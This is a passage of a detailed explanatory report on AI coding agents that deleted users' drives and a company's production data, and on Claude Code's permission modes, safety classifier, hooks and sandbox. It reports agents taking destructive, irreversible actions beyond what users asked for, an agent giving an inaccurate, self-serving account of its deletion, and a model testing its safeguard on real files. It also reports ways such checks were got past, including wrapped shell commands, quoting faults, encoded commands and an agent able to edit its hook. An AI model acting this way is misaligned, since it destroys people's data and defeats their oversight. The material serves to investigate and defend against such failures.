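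The agent's maker may also have a copy of the command, because the model normally runs on a company's servers. In *Cursor wiped out my hard disk*, staff asked which model the user had chosen, whether the agent could run commands without approval, and for a request ID or a screenshot of the command. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, they asked for the exact command and the conversation's ID. A user can write down these short IDs before turning off the computer.

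### Where the fault lay

Logs can show the step at which a harmless request became a destructive command. Deciding who was at fault also requires judging who should have prevented it, and more than one party can be at fault. Cursor's staff, replying in *Cursor wiped out my hard disk*, mentioned quotation marks that fail between PowerShell and cmd, the lack of a sandbox on Windows, and the `/q` switch. The model wrote the quotation marks and the switch, but Cursor was responsible for the missing sandbox.

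In a quoting accident, the shell is the easiest component to rule out as faulty, because PowerShell handles the backslash as documented. To judge the model, an investigator needs the command and the input the model had received before writing it. The input matters because deleting a folder that the user wrongly called disposable is a smaller mistake than deleting one at a path the model made up.

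The program's version can matter too. Windows Forum's *Claude Code 2.1.288 Fixes Dangerous rm Bypass, but npm Stable Lags* (2026), published three days before Cook's thread, describes a gap in Claude Code's check on `rm` commands aimed at critical paths. A command wrapped in `bash -c` or `sh -c` could get past the check in bypass mode, or where the user's rules allowed shell commands. Version 2.1.288 closed the gap, but the stable release on npm, a common source for installing the program, was still 2.1.285. The gap would be a serious candidate for the cause if Cook's agent had used a Unix-style shell, but it does not fit a PowerShell command.

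The version also helps show which protections the user turned off. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward. A user of that version who ran in bypass mode had either chosen it or inherited it from a settings file.

### What the agent's own account is worth

Many users who lose files first ask the agent what happened. The answer can be accurate, because within the same session the model's input usually still includes its earlier commands and their output, so it may quote the command that deleted the files word for word. In a long session, though, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and a new session starts without them. The model can still write a fluent answer in either case, and the user cannot tell from the wording whether it had the original commands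 and output.

Questions about motive are harder still, because asking "Why did you delete my drive?" presupposes that the model did it and invites an apology. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe posted a reply from a Claude model running in Antigravity. According to the reply, a command had been running for more than 16 minutes and "went rogue", which a command cannot do. The command it quotes, `cmd /c "rd /s /q"`, is more useful because someone could look it up in the log. The quoted command has no path, so the account is incomplete.

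The best-known confession came from an agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The founder's post, copied to a FreeBSD forum as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes how Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds with one request to the hosting company. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. HotHardware covered the incident in *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. The list shows that the model could match the event to a set of rules afterwards, but not whether it took those rules into account when it sent the request. The hosting company's record of that request would be much better evidence of what happened.

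A model may even lack the information that a log exists. *Working With Claude Code Transcripts* gives a first-hand account of repeatedly asking Claude to keep a transcript of each session. Claude forgot, or produced "transcripts" that contained summaries. Despite many questions, it never mentioned that Claude Code was already saving complete transcripts, which the user learned from a web search. An agent's account is therefore best used to suggest a command and a time, which a person then has to find in the transcript file.

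### Replaying the command

Once an investigator knows the exact command, they can test whether it would have caused the damage. They should run it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterward. The virtual machine should have no access to the real computer's folders or to network drives, because a command that empties one drive may also delete files on others.

Copying the command out of the transcript needs care. Transcripts use a format called JSON, which puts an extra backslash before every quotation mark and every backslash. Suppose the agent ran this harmless and correctly quoted command:

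```
rmdir /s /q "C:\work\tmp"
```

The transcript would show it like this:

```
rmdir /s /q \"C:\\work\\tmp\"
```

The second version closely resembles the quoting error that has emptied other people's drives. Someone who reads the raw file could diagnose a fault that never happened, and pasting the raw line into PowerShell would test a different command. PowerShell's `ConvertFrom-Json` restores the original text.

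The virtual machine should have the same versions of Windows and PowerShell, the same working folder and the same variables as the real computer, with dummy files in place of real ones. If the original folders contained junctions, the virtual machine should have them too. Turning on script block logging and process events before the test would provide the records that the real computer lacked.

A dry run can come before the deletion. Replacing `rmdir /s /q` with `echo`, which only prints text, turns the earlier example into this:

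```
cmd /c "echo \"C:\work\tmp\""
```

According to the steps in the previous section, Windows PowerShell 5.1 should print `\ C:\work\tmp\`, where the leading `\` is the stray root directory. The investigator can then run the real command and compare the files that survive with those that survived on the damaged computer.

Typing the command by hand can give a different result, because agent programs often add text around a command before passing it to a shell. Running it through the same version of the agent program reproduces the original conditions more closely. If the replay empties the drive, the command could have caused the loss, but confirming that it did requires evidence from the transcript and journal. If the files remain under matching conditions, that explanation is probably wrong. Neither result shows how often the model would write such a command.

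### Cook's case, claim by claim

In the table, "shown" would mean that a public record, such as a log or transcript, supports the claim. "Stated by Cook" means that Cook made the claim in his first thread, and "second-hand" means that the claim comes from press accounts.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of C: were gone | Stated by Cook | His thread of 6 October |
| An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 deleted them | Stated by Cook | The same thread |
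| The agent program was Claude Code | Second-hand | Bliźniuk and Life.ru |
| Cook had turned off the permission prompts | Second-hand | Bliźniuk and Life.ru |
| He recovered about 98% of the data | Second-hand | Bliźniuk and Life.ru |
| A malformed PowerShell command was the trigger | Second-hand, as a suspicion | Bliźniuk and Life.ru, who disagree on its origin |
| The exact command, its target and the task | Unknown | |
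| The versions of Claude Code and PowerShell | Unknown | |
| Which part was at fault | Unknown | |

None of the claims in the table has been established, but the basic story is likely to be true. Cook blamed his own setup from the start, which people who invent a grievance seldom do, and neither article reports that Anthropic's Boris Cherny disputed that the deletion happened. Cherny's reply also makes it very likely that the program was Claude Code.

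The evidence is weakest for the command itself. If Cook kept Claude Code's default settings, his transcript was on the drive that the agent emptied, and the nightly copies on his NAS would not have included the last few lines. He may have reported the command from his screen, from a recovered transcript, or from memory. Publishing that line of the transcript with its timestamp would change several rows of the table.

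### Who named PowerShell

Bliźniuk credits the PowerShell explanation to Anthropic, and Life.ru credits it to Cook. There is little evidence for Bliźniuk's attribution. He quotes no statement and names nobody at Anthropic, and no known published Anthropic statement about the case mentions PowerShell. He worked from other sites, so he was probably summarising other people's summaries of a conversation on X that included both Cook and Cherny. In that kind of retelling, one person's remark can easily be credited to the other.

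Another possibility is that Cook asked Claude what went wrong and passed on its answer, which one writer then credited to Claude's maker and the other to Cook. This is a guess, but it would explain both versions. If it is right, the PowerShell explanation started as an agent's account of its own accident.

The conflict remains unresolved. Until Anthropic or Cook publishes a firmer account, the safest reading is Life.ru's report that Cook suspected a PowerShell error. His suspicion is plausible because the same kind of error has emptied other drives, but it still needs to be tested.

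### Why reports give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of losses divided by the number of sessions in which a loss could have happened. News reports cover a few of the losses but don't give the number of sessions. The coverage could look the same whether there were ten deletions in 100,000 sessions or ten in 100 million. The first rate is one in 10,000, which should worry anyone who uses an agent daily, and the second is one in 10 million.

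Bliźniuk writes that such mishaps are multiplying rapidly every month, but he gives no count. More reports could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have started to look for these stories. Many losses also go unreported, particularly when the victim has a good backup.

Cook's earlier long sessions without trouble don't settle the matter either. If he had run 500 sessions and lost his drive in one, the simple estimate of the risk would be one in 500 per session, but with a single event the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. Even that range assumes Cook is a randomly chosen user, and people heard of him because he lost his drive. The same applies to *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, whose author had subscribed to Cursor for over a year and wrote that his usual model, Composer 2.5, had never done anything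 like it.

Company statements can have the same gap. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, whom Willison (2026) quotes, said that GPT-5.6's unexpected deletions happened most commonly in full access mode without a sandbox. How much riskier that mode is also depends on how many sessions use it. Suppose 80% of the deletions happened in full access mode. If 80% of all sessions also used that mode, a deletion was no more likely there than in other sessions. If only 25% did, it was 12 times as likely. Only the companies can count the sessions, and Anthropic has published some figures on harmful ones.

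Comparing models from news reports is even less reliable. Similar losses have happened with Codex, in a case Gizmochina reported, and with Cursor's Composer models. A popular model will appear in more reports than an obscure one with the same failure rate. A model whose users mostly work on Windows will have more accidents when commands pass between PowerShell and cmd, and one that people leave running all night will issue more commands per session. Headlines make the comparison harder still. Those about PocketOS focused on Claude, although the agent program was Cursor and the hosting company accepted the request that deleted the backups.

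A fair comparison would run each model on the same clean-up tasks many times, with the same agent program, shell and permission mode, and count the deletions outside the intended folder. If a model makes such a mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss it about nine times out of ten.

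## Choosing what the agent may do without asking

Users have to decide how closely to supervise an agent, even though nobody outside the AI companies can work out how often agents delete the wrong files. In Claude Code, they do this mostly by choosing a permission mode. When the model proposes a command, Claude Code can show it to the user first (manual mode), have a second model review it (auto mode), or run it straight away (bypass mode, which Cook chose).

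### What each mode does with a command

In manual mode, Claude Code lets the model read files but stops before most file edits, shell commands and network connections and waits for the user to approve or refuse the action. According to Life.ru, Cook switched the checks off because he wanted the AI to work for long periods without human intervention. Manual mode is poorly suited to that because an agent that asks for permission after the user has gone to bed does nothing more until morning.

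In bypass mode, commands run as soon as the model issues them, unless the user's own deny rules or a few fixed checks block them. Anthropic's documentation recommends this mode only for isolated environments, such as a virtual machine, where the agent cannot damage the main computer. The first time a user starts an interactive session in bypass mode, Claude Code shows a warning and asks the user to accept responsibility for what happens. It saves the answer and skips the warning in later sessions, so a regular user may not have seen it for months. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code also refuses to start in bypass mode from the root account, which has unlimited rights, unless it detects a sandbox. The documentation doesn't mention a similar restriction for Windows administrators.

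In plan mode, the model is supposed to study a project and propose changes without making them. Claude Code doesn't enforce this restriction in an interactive terminal session that has bypass mode available. The model is still instructed only to plan, but if it issues a deletion command anyway, the command generally runs.

Auto mode removes most of the waiting, but the second model, the classifier, can let a dangerous command through or block a harmless one.

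| Mode | Who or what decides on a shell command | Main cost to the user | With nobody at the keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user, except where a rule already allows the command | Frequent interruptions | The session waits at the first prompt |
| Auto | Usually the classifier | A short delay, occasional wrong blocks and, on some plans, extra charges | Work continues unless repeated blocks bring the prompts back |
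| Bypass | Nobody, apart from deny rules and a few fixed checks | Little chance of stopping a bad command | Work continues |

Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode lets `rm`, `rmdir` and `Remove-Item` run without a prompt inside the project folder, although its name suggests that it approves only changes to files. The `dontAsk` mode refuses everything that would normally need approval unless the user has allowed it in advance. It never waits for an answer, so it works well for a nightly job with a known list of commands. It would have been awkward for open-ended programming like Cook's, where nobody can list every command beforehand.

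### Why people stop reading the prompts

In its 7 August 2026 announcement explaining why auto mode would become the default, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with its March figure of 93%. These figures aren't proof of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Anthropic also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People do push back on some dialogues, then, but they can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of attention.

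Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any shell command, and many more allow any command that starts with `python` or `node`, which run scripts. A Python script can delete a folder as easily as `rmdir` can, so a user with such a rule may never see a prompt before the agent deletes a folder, even in manual mode.

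Users start 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode, so Cook's choice is common. Some of those sessions may have run inside virtual machines, as Anthropic recommends, but the announcement doesn't separate them from sessions on ordinary computers like his.

### What goes to the classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of 25 March 2026, explains the original design, parts of which the company has since changed. According to the documentation of late November 2026, Claude Code takes each proposed action through a fixed series of steps and stops at the first one that decides what happens to it.

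Claude Code first checks the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the action and an allow rule usually approves it, but Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules while auto mode is on. Otherwise, a rule that permits every PowerShell command would let every PowerShell deletion skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, stay in force.

If no rule applies, Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder. It makes exceptions for some sensitive places, such as its own configuration and the `.git` folder, where Git keeps a project's history. Anthropic said in March that ordinary edits skip review because users can inspect them through version control. Users whose projects aren't under version control don't have that protection.

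Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most deletion commands. By late November, fixed checks handled certain deletions of drive roots and other critical folders before they reached the classifier. This was a recent change for `rm` and `rmdir`. In its documentation of 23 September, two weeks before Cook's post, Anthropic still wrote that the classifier approved or blocked those deletions.

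### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives only part of the session. In March, this included the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including its commands and the text of any files it wrote, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. By November, it also included `CLAUDE.md`, a file in which users write standing instructions for a project, and omitted read-only lookups such as file searches.

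Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might write that a folder is "definitely" its own, and the classifier could accept this as fact. In the company's tests, including the explanations and command output made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Withholding the user's messages as well as the explanations and output produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

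Under this design, the classifier lacks facts that the agent has already discovered. For example, the agent might list a folder and find that one of its subfolders is a junction leading to the user's real data. The classifier would receive a later command to delete the folder, but not the listing that shows the danger. Anthropic has partly addressed this problem for projects under Git. Before a command such as `rm -rf` that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier.

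The classifier's instructions cover deletions inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. Under them, the classifier has to judge what an action would do rather than how the command looks, so it should assess the script's contents too.

### Two stages of review

In the March design, the classifier first gives a one-word verdict on whether to block the action. Its instructions for this stage are to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to allow the action, it runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and its second verdict is final.

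The two stages save time and reduce false alarms. When Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%.

The second stage also allows some actions that the first stage correctly stopped. On a set of real dangerous actions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. Many users would probably have gone back to bypass mode if the system had stopped a long job 85 times.

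The classifier ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 in March and on Sonnet 5 by default in November. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the main model's requests, rather than through separate requests from Claude Code. The November documentation doesn't describe the two stages, but it still refers readers to the March post for details, so the basic design is probably the same. The March error rates may no longer apply.

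### What follows a block

A block doesn't normally end the session. The agent receives a refusal with a reason, which in most sessions is now just the name of the rule that applied. In the March design, it also receives an instruction to look for a safer method without trying to get around the decision. The user gets a notification and can later open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for another attempt.

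After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user again. The user can't change these limits. If the user is asleep, the session waits, as it would in manual mode. Non-interactive runs have no prompt to display. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. By November, it refused the action and let the agent continue.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't delete anything outside this folder", the classifier treats that as a reason to block such a deletion, even where its standard rules would allow it. But the classifier reads the limit from the session record each time, and in a long session the summary that replaces older messages may omit it. A limit stated at the start of a job lasting many hours is therefore least reliable near the end. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit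 that must hold throughout.

Permission given in conversation clears a block only if the message names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can delete things" would not authorise deleting a particular folder of old photographs. By default, permission given this way covers one action.

Auto mode would have met most of Cook's stated need, since it runs for hours without routine prompts. Its practical problems are mostly in the setup. If auto mode is unavailable, for example because the chosen model doesn't support it, Claude Code starts in manual mode, and an overnight job may stop at its first command. A user who presses Shift+Tab to change modes may pass through bypass mode on the way to auto mode if both are enabled. The status bar shows the current mode, which is worth checking before leaving the computer.

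### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval is a study it described in the August announcement. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The testers knew the study was evaluated, but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even when approved.

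The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Subtraction gives the other two combinations:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
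| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode and the testers both allowed 110 of the commands, and the testers alone blocked another six. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and 15% of those it blocked, so commands that got past auto mode also tended to get past people. Careful owners reading commands for their own computers could do much better than these testers, but the study didn't test that.

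The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful than people working on their own machines, because they had no files of their own to lose and, as paid participants, may have wanted to finish quickly. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The setting does not explain the decline over time as easily. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The day after the announcement, Simon Willison accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode was better than constant approvals, but also pointed to the 11% it would have missed.

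The study's setting probably made the classifier's task easier than it is in real accidents. The classifier compares the command with the user's request, and because someone had inserted the dangerous command, it may not have followed from what the tester asked for. Real mistaken deletions usually happen while the agent is carrying out the user's request. When a user asks for a clean-up and the agent deletes the wrong folder, the command looks much more like something the user wanted. The commands in the study were also "clearly" dangerous, while several commands that have emptied Windows drives looked harmless.

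The announcement doesn't list the commands or specify how many different ones the vendor used, which affects how far readers can rely on the 89%. The figure covers a wide range of mistakes if the vendor used 1,000 different commands. But if it used 20 and repeated each about 50 times, two or three commands that the classifier always misses could account for most of the 11%.

The published result also covers only dangerous commands, so a useless reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The best figure for wrongly blocked commands is still the 0.4% from March, which comes from a different test.

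### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A fully reversible action, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scored 10.

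Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto ones. The reported percentages would then mean that 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions were seriously harmful, making auto mode slightly worse overall. These session counts are invented, but the published percentages don't rule them out.

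Users also chose their own modes. They may have kept manual approval for production databases and used auto mode for safer work. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The reverse is also possible.

The comparison is still useful because it concerns real mistakes rather than inserted ones, and it agrees with the tester study. It is less relevant to Cook's case because it includes no figure for bypass mode. The severity scale also doesn't fit his loss very well, since a wiped home computer may be a disaster for its owner but not resemble damage to a company's production systems.

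### Miss rates since March

The 17% in the March post was the full system's miss rate on 52 real actions where an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It called 17% "the honest number" because these actions came from agents trying to do their job. The sample was small, so the rate corresponds to only about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%.

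In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A request to clean up old files could lead to the same mistake. Anthropic reported that it had tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but had found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

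The August announcement has newer figures, but none from a repeat of the test on real unauthorised actions. The miss rate in the tester study was 11%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, ran a separate two-week trial in which it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo had withheld some attacks from Anthropic for the second test. Among these, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

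The 17%, 11% and 7% figures each come from a different set of actions, so they don't show a steady improvement. Only the change from 12% to 7% compares two versions of the classifier on the same kind of test. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use. In April 2026, researchers outside the company published a stress test of an early version of auto mode.

### Would auto mode have stopped this deletion?

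Boris Cherny's prediction that auto mode would very likely have prevented Cook's loss is credible. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, gives "mass deleting files" as its first example of what the classifier looks for. According to the September documentation, the classifier by default blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. An obvious command to empty the C: drive would fall under that rule. Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped a Claude agent inside the company from killing processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and carrying out queued deletions there.

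Cook had no such review in bypass mode, and even an imperfect classifier might have caught his command. If the published miss rates of between 7% and 17% applied to that command, a classifier would probably have caught it.

Whether they apply depends on how the command was written. If it plainly named the root directory, "very likely" seems right. If it used a variable with no value, the answer is less certain for October. By late November, the classifier's default rules covered recursive forced deletions that targeted a variable never assigned in the conversation. A fixed check also refused some forms of these deletions before they reached the classifier.

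A quoting fault would be the hardest case, because the command can appear to delete only a small temporary folder while the shell deletes the whole drive. The rule about files that existed before the session might not help, since the agent may have created that folder itself, and deleting it would be routine. To block the command, the classifier would have to work out how PowerShell and cmd would each treat the quotation marks. It is instructed to consider a command's real effect, but the model that wrote the command had presumably misjudged that effect, and a second model from the same company may make the same mistake. Anthropic's published figures include no separate miss rate for malformed commands.

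The chance that auto mode would have blocked Cook's command depends on whether the command looked dangerous or looked like a narrow clean-up. For a rough estimate, suppose auto mode blocks 89% of commands that look dangerous, as in the tester study, and, as a guess, half of those that look like narrow clean-ups. If Cook's command was equally likely to be of either kind, the chance of a block was about 70%. If it was certainly a quoting fault, and so looked like a narrow clean-up, the chance was 50%. It is therefore fair to say that auto mode would probably have blocked the command, but nobody has published enough about the command to call a block very likely.

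Cook or Anthropic could test the prediction if the session transcript survives. They would need to give the classifier the user's messages and the agent's earlier commands as well as the deletion command, because its verdict depends on what the user had authorised. They should run the test many times, since a model can give different verdicts on the same input. Ideally they would use the classifier in service on 6 October, because a newer one might block a command the old one would have allowed.

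## Blocking deletions by rule and by isolation

Cook wrote on the first day that he should have had hooks blocking `rmdir` in certain directories. A hook applies the same test to every command, whereas auto mode's classifier can allow a command once and block it another time. But a hook that only checks for the word `rmdir` misses several ordinary ways to empty a Windows drive. Even a careful hook cannot determine what a script will delete once it is running, so the user needs limits that the operating system enforces to block those deletions.

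### How a hook refuses a command

Claude Code runs a `PreToolUse` hook after the model issues a command and before any shell receives it. Claude Code starts the user's script and passes it a JSON description of the command. According to The Prompt Shelf, an unofficial guide, the main fields are the current folder, the permission mode, the tool name and the exact command.

The script signals its decision through its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Code 2 blocks the command, and Claude Code passes the script's error message to the model so that it can try something else. Code 0 with no other output leaves the decision to the usual permission checks. Any other code counts as a fault in the hook, and the command goes ahead.

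A broken hook therefore blocks nothing, and the agent carries on as usual. By default, Windows PowerShell doesn't run script files on desktop editions of Windows, so a hook written in PowerShell fails with code 1 every time unless the user starts it with `-ExecutionPolicy Bypass`. On 3 November, Anthropic (2026) added an option that makes a failed hook block the action, but only for hooks in its Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers who build their own agents.

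Anthropic's hooks reference includes an example that blocks commands containing `rm -rf`, but it gives little protection to a Windows user who copies it. According to Anthropic, the example's matcher, the filter that decides when the hook runs, covers Bash tool calls and the commands of a tool called Monitor. On Windows, Claude Code can also send commands through a separate PowerShell tool, whose gradual rollout Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records in April. A `Remove-Item` command sent through PowerShell would not trigger the example, so the matcher needs to be `Bash|PowerShell`. The text match is also narrow, since `rm -r -f` does the same thing as `rm -rf` but is not blocked.

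Another example, from Anthropic's hooks guide, compares the path of a proposed file edit with a list of protected names such as `.env`. It stops the agent's editing tool from changing those files but doesn't stop a shell command from deleting them.

Deny rules are simpler. Each is a line in the settings file, such as `Bash(rm *)`, and Claude Code refuses every command that matches it. According to Anthropic, these rules have also matched commands started through `sudo`, `env` and similar Unix programs since April, but its entry on the change does not list `cmd /c`. Deny rules suit commands that the user never wants to run, but developers routinely delete build folders, and a rule against `rm` would block those deletions too. On Windows, denying the whole Bash tool can also turn off the PowerShell tool, which leaves the agent with no shell. Anthropic added a startup warning about this on 1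 October.

Deny rules and hooks both work in bypass mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules still apply in that mode. Crosley writes in the unofficial guide *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that hooks run before any permission-mode check, so a hook's refusal also holds. Cook's idea was therefore compatible with the mode he used.

An agent blocked by a hook could edit the hook's files because, as Anthropic notes, bypass mode skips the prompts that normally protect certain paths. The script is safest in a folder that the agent's account cannot change. An administrator can also register the hook in Claude Code's managed settings, which an ordinary account cannot edit.

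### A hook that checks the path

The following hook blocks deletions based on where they would happen. The project is in `C:\work\app`. "Refuse" means exit code 2, and "no objection" means exit code 0.

```
on any error: refuse

read the command and the current folder from the JSON input
if the command contains no known deletion command: no objection

for each path the command would delete:
    target = full path, starting from the current folder
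    target = target after following junctions and symbolic links
    if target is the root directory of a drive: refuse
    if target is the user profile, or contains it: refuse
    if target is not inside C:\work\app: refuse

no objection
```

The tests for a drive root and the user profile are there in case someone changes the project path. Normally the last test blocks both deletions, since neither location is inside the project. But many hooks take the project to be the folder in which the user started Claude Code, and without the two earlier tests, a user who started it in `C:\` would authorise the deletion of almost everything on the drive.

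The script also has to check correctly whether a path is inside a folder. `C:\work\app-old` begins with the same characters as `C:\work\app` but is a different folder, so the script should compare against `C:\work\app\`, with the final backslash, and ignore capitalization. Git's Bash shell writes `C:\work\app` as `/c/work/app`, so the script has to convert such paths before comparing them.

The table compares how this hook and a filter that only looks for `rmdir` handle four commands the agent might issue from the project folder.

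| Command | Filter for `rmdir` | Path-checking hook | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Remove-Item .\build -Recurse -Force` | Allows | Allows | A search for junctions inside `build` |
| `Remove-Item C:\ -Recurse -Force` | Allows | Refuses | Refusal of variables and folder changes |
| `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q C:\"` | Refuses | Refuses | Refusal of all deletions through a second shell |
| `python clean.py` | Allows | Allows | Limits outside the hook |

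Deleting the build folder is normal work, and the hook should allow it. If the hook follows links in the target path, it catches the case where `build` is itself a junction to another drive, but misses a junction deeper down, as in the loss of 48,000 files that SC Media UK reported. To catch that, it would have to search the whole folder and refuse the deletion if any link led out of the project. Anthropic's own programmers missed this too, and the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205* record a fix for Claude Code deleting files through a junction when it removed a worktree, an extra working copy of a Git project.

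The second command empties the drive without using the word `rmdir`, which is the problem with Cook's original idea. The hook needs to recognise every PowerShell name for the command, including `ri` and `erase`.

The hook must also be able to work out the target. In `Remove-Item "$dir\*" -Recurse -Force`, the target depends on a variable that the hook can't read, because the hook runs as a separate program outside the agent's shell. The safe response is to refuse and tell the model to write out the full path. Changing folders causes a similar problem because the JSON gives the folder before the command starts. In `cd \; Remove-Item * -Recurse`, the hook would take the asterisk to mean the project's files instead of those at the root of the drive. *github CometixSpace/claude-code v2.1.149* lists a fix for a related fault in Claude Code. The permission check had overlooked PowerShell's short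 forms `cd..`, `cd\`, `cd~` and `X:`, so a later command could read files outside the workspace.

The third command is easy to refuse because `C:\` appears in the text. A quoting mistake is harder:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\work\app\tmp\""
```

The hook would extract `C:\work\app\tmp`, find it inside the project and not block the command, but Windows PowerShell 5.1 would also pass cmd a lone backslash. A hook could use PowerShell's parser to split the command the way PowerShell does, but it would also have to apply cmd's rules. Blocking every deletion that passes through a second shell is much easier, and the error message can suggest `Remove-Item -LiteralPath`. This rule would have blocked the commands that emptied Aleksey_Nm's D: drive and the production server. The hook should also block PowerShell's `-EncodedCommand` option, which accepts commands in an encoded form that hides any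 deletion words.

The fourth command contains nothing for the hook to test. The hook could open `clean.py` and look for `shutil.rmtree`, Python's function for deleting a folder and its contents, but the script may calculate the path as it runs or call a second script. `npm run clean` runs whatever command the project's settings file gives that name. Refusing all scripts would make the agent useless for most programming. Notebookcheck's report of deleted `pycache` folders also involved a deletion in a script, so this is a realistic way to lose a drive.

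Checking a command's text before the shell runs it also assumes that nothing changes in between. Anthropic's *Changelog* describes a fault, fixed in version 2.1.251, in which the file tools followed a symbolic link swapped in after the permission check. A merely careless agent is unlikely to make such a swap. A more ordinary problem occurred on Windows, where long commands were cut short before they reached Git's Bash shell. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the official notes, lists a fix for this in December. Before the fix, a hook could have approved a full command while the shell received only the beginning, perhaps ending partway through a path.

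The user can test the hook without deleting anything, by saving a sample of the JSON in a file and passing it to the script:

```
{"cwd": "C:\\work\\app", "tool_name": "PowerShell",
 "tool_input": {"command": "Remove-Item C:\\ -Recurse -Force"}}
```

The script only reads this text, so a mistake in it produces the wrong exit code but does no damage. Asking the agent to try a real deletion is a bad idea. In the case Tom's Hardware reported, a model deleted 700 GB when it tested its deletion safeguard on the real home directory.

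The hook will sometimes block harmless commands, such as `git commit -m "Remove rmdir call"`, because they contain a deletion word. It also starts a new program for every shell command, which adds a fraction of a second to each. And it allows any deletion inside `C:\work\app`, so the agent can still destroy the project one folder at a time.

### Whether the built-in sandbox covers Windows

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts supervising what an agent does with limiting what it can do. Anthropic writes that it has put most of its engineering effort into the second approach. A sandbox takes this approach because the operating system applies the limit when a program tries to delete a file, whether the deletion came from `Remove-Item`, a second shell or a Python script.

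Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files and write inside the workspace, and blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which appeals to someone like Cook, who wanted long sessions without interruptions.

Anthropic describes two sandboxing mechanisms for Claude Code, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Seatbelt is part of macOS, and bubblewrap depends on features of the Linux kernel, so neither can restrict PowerShell running directly on Windows. Anthropic names no Windows equivalent. Windows users are safer assuming that the sandbox does not restrict native PowerShell commands, unless the `/sandbox` screen in their version shows otherwise.

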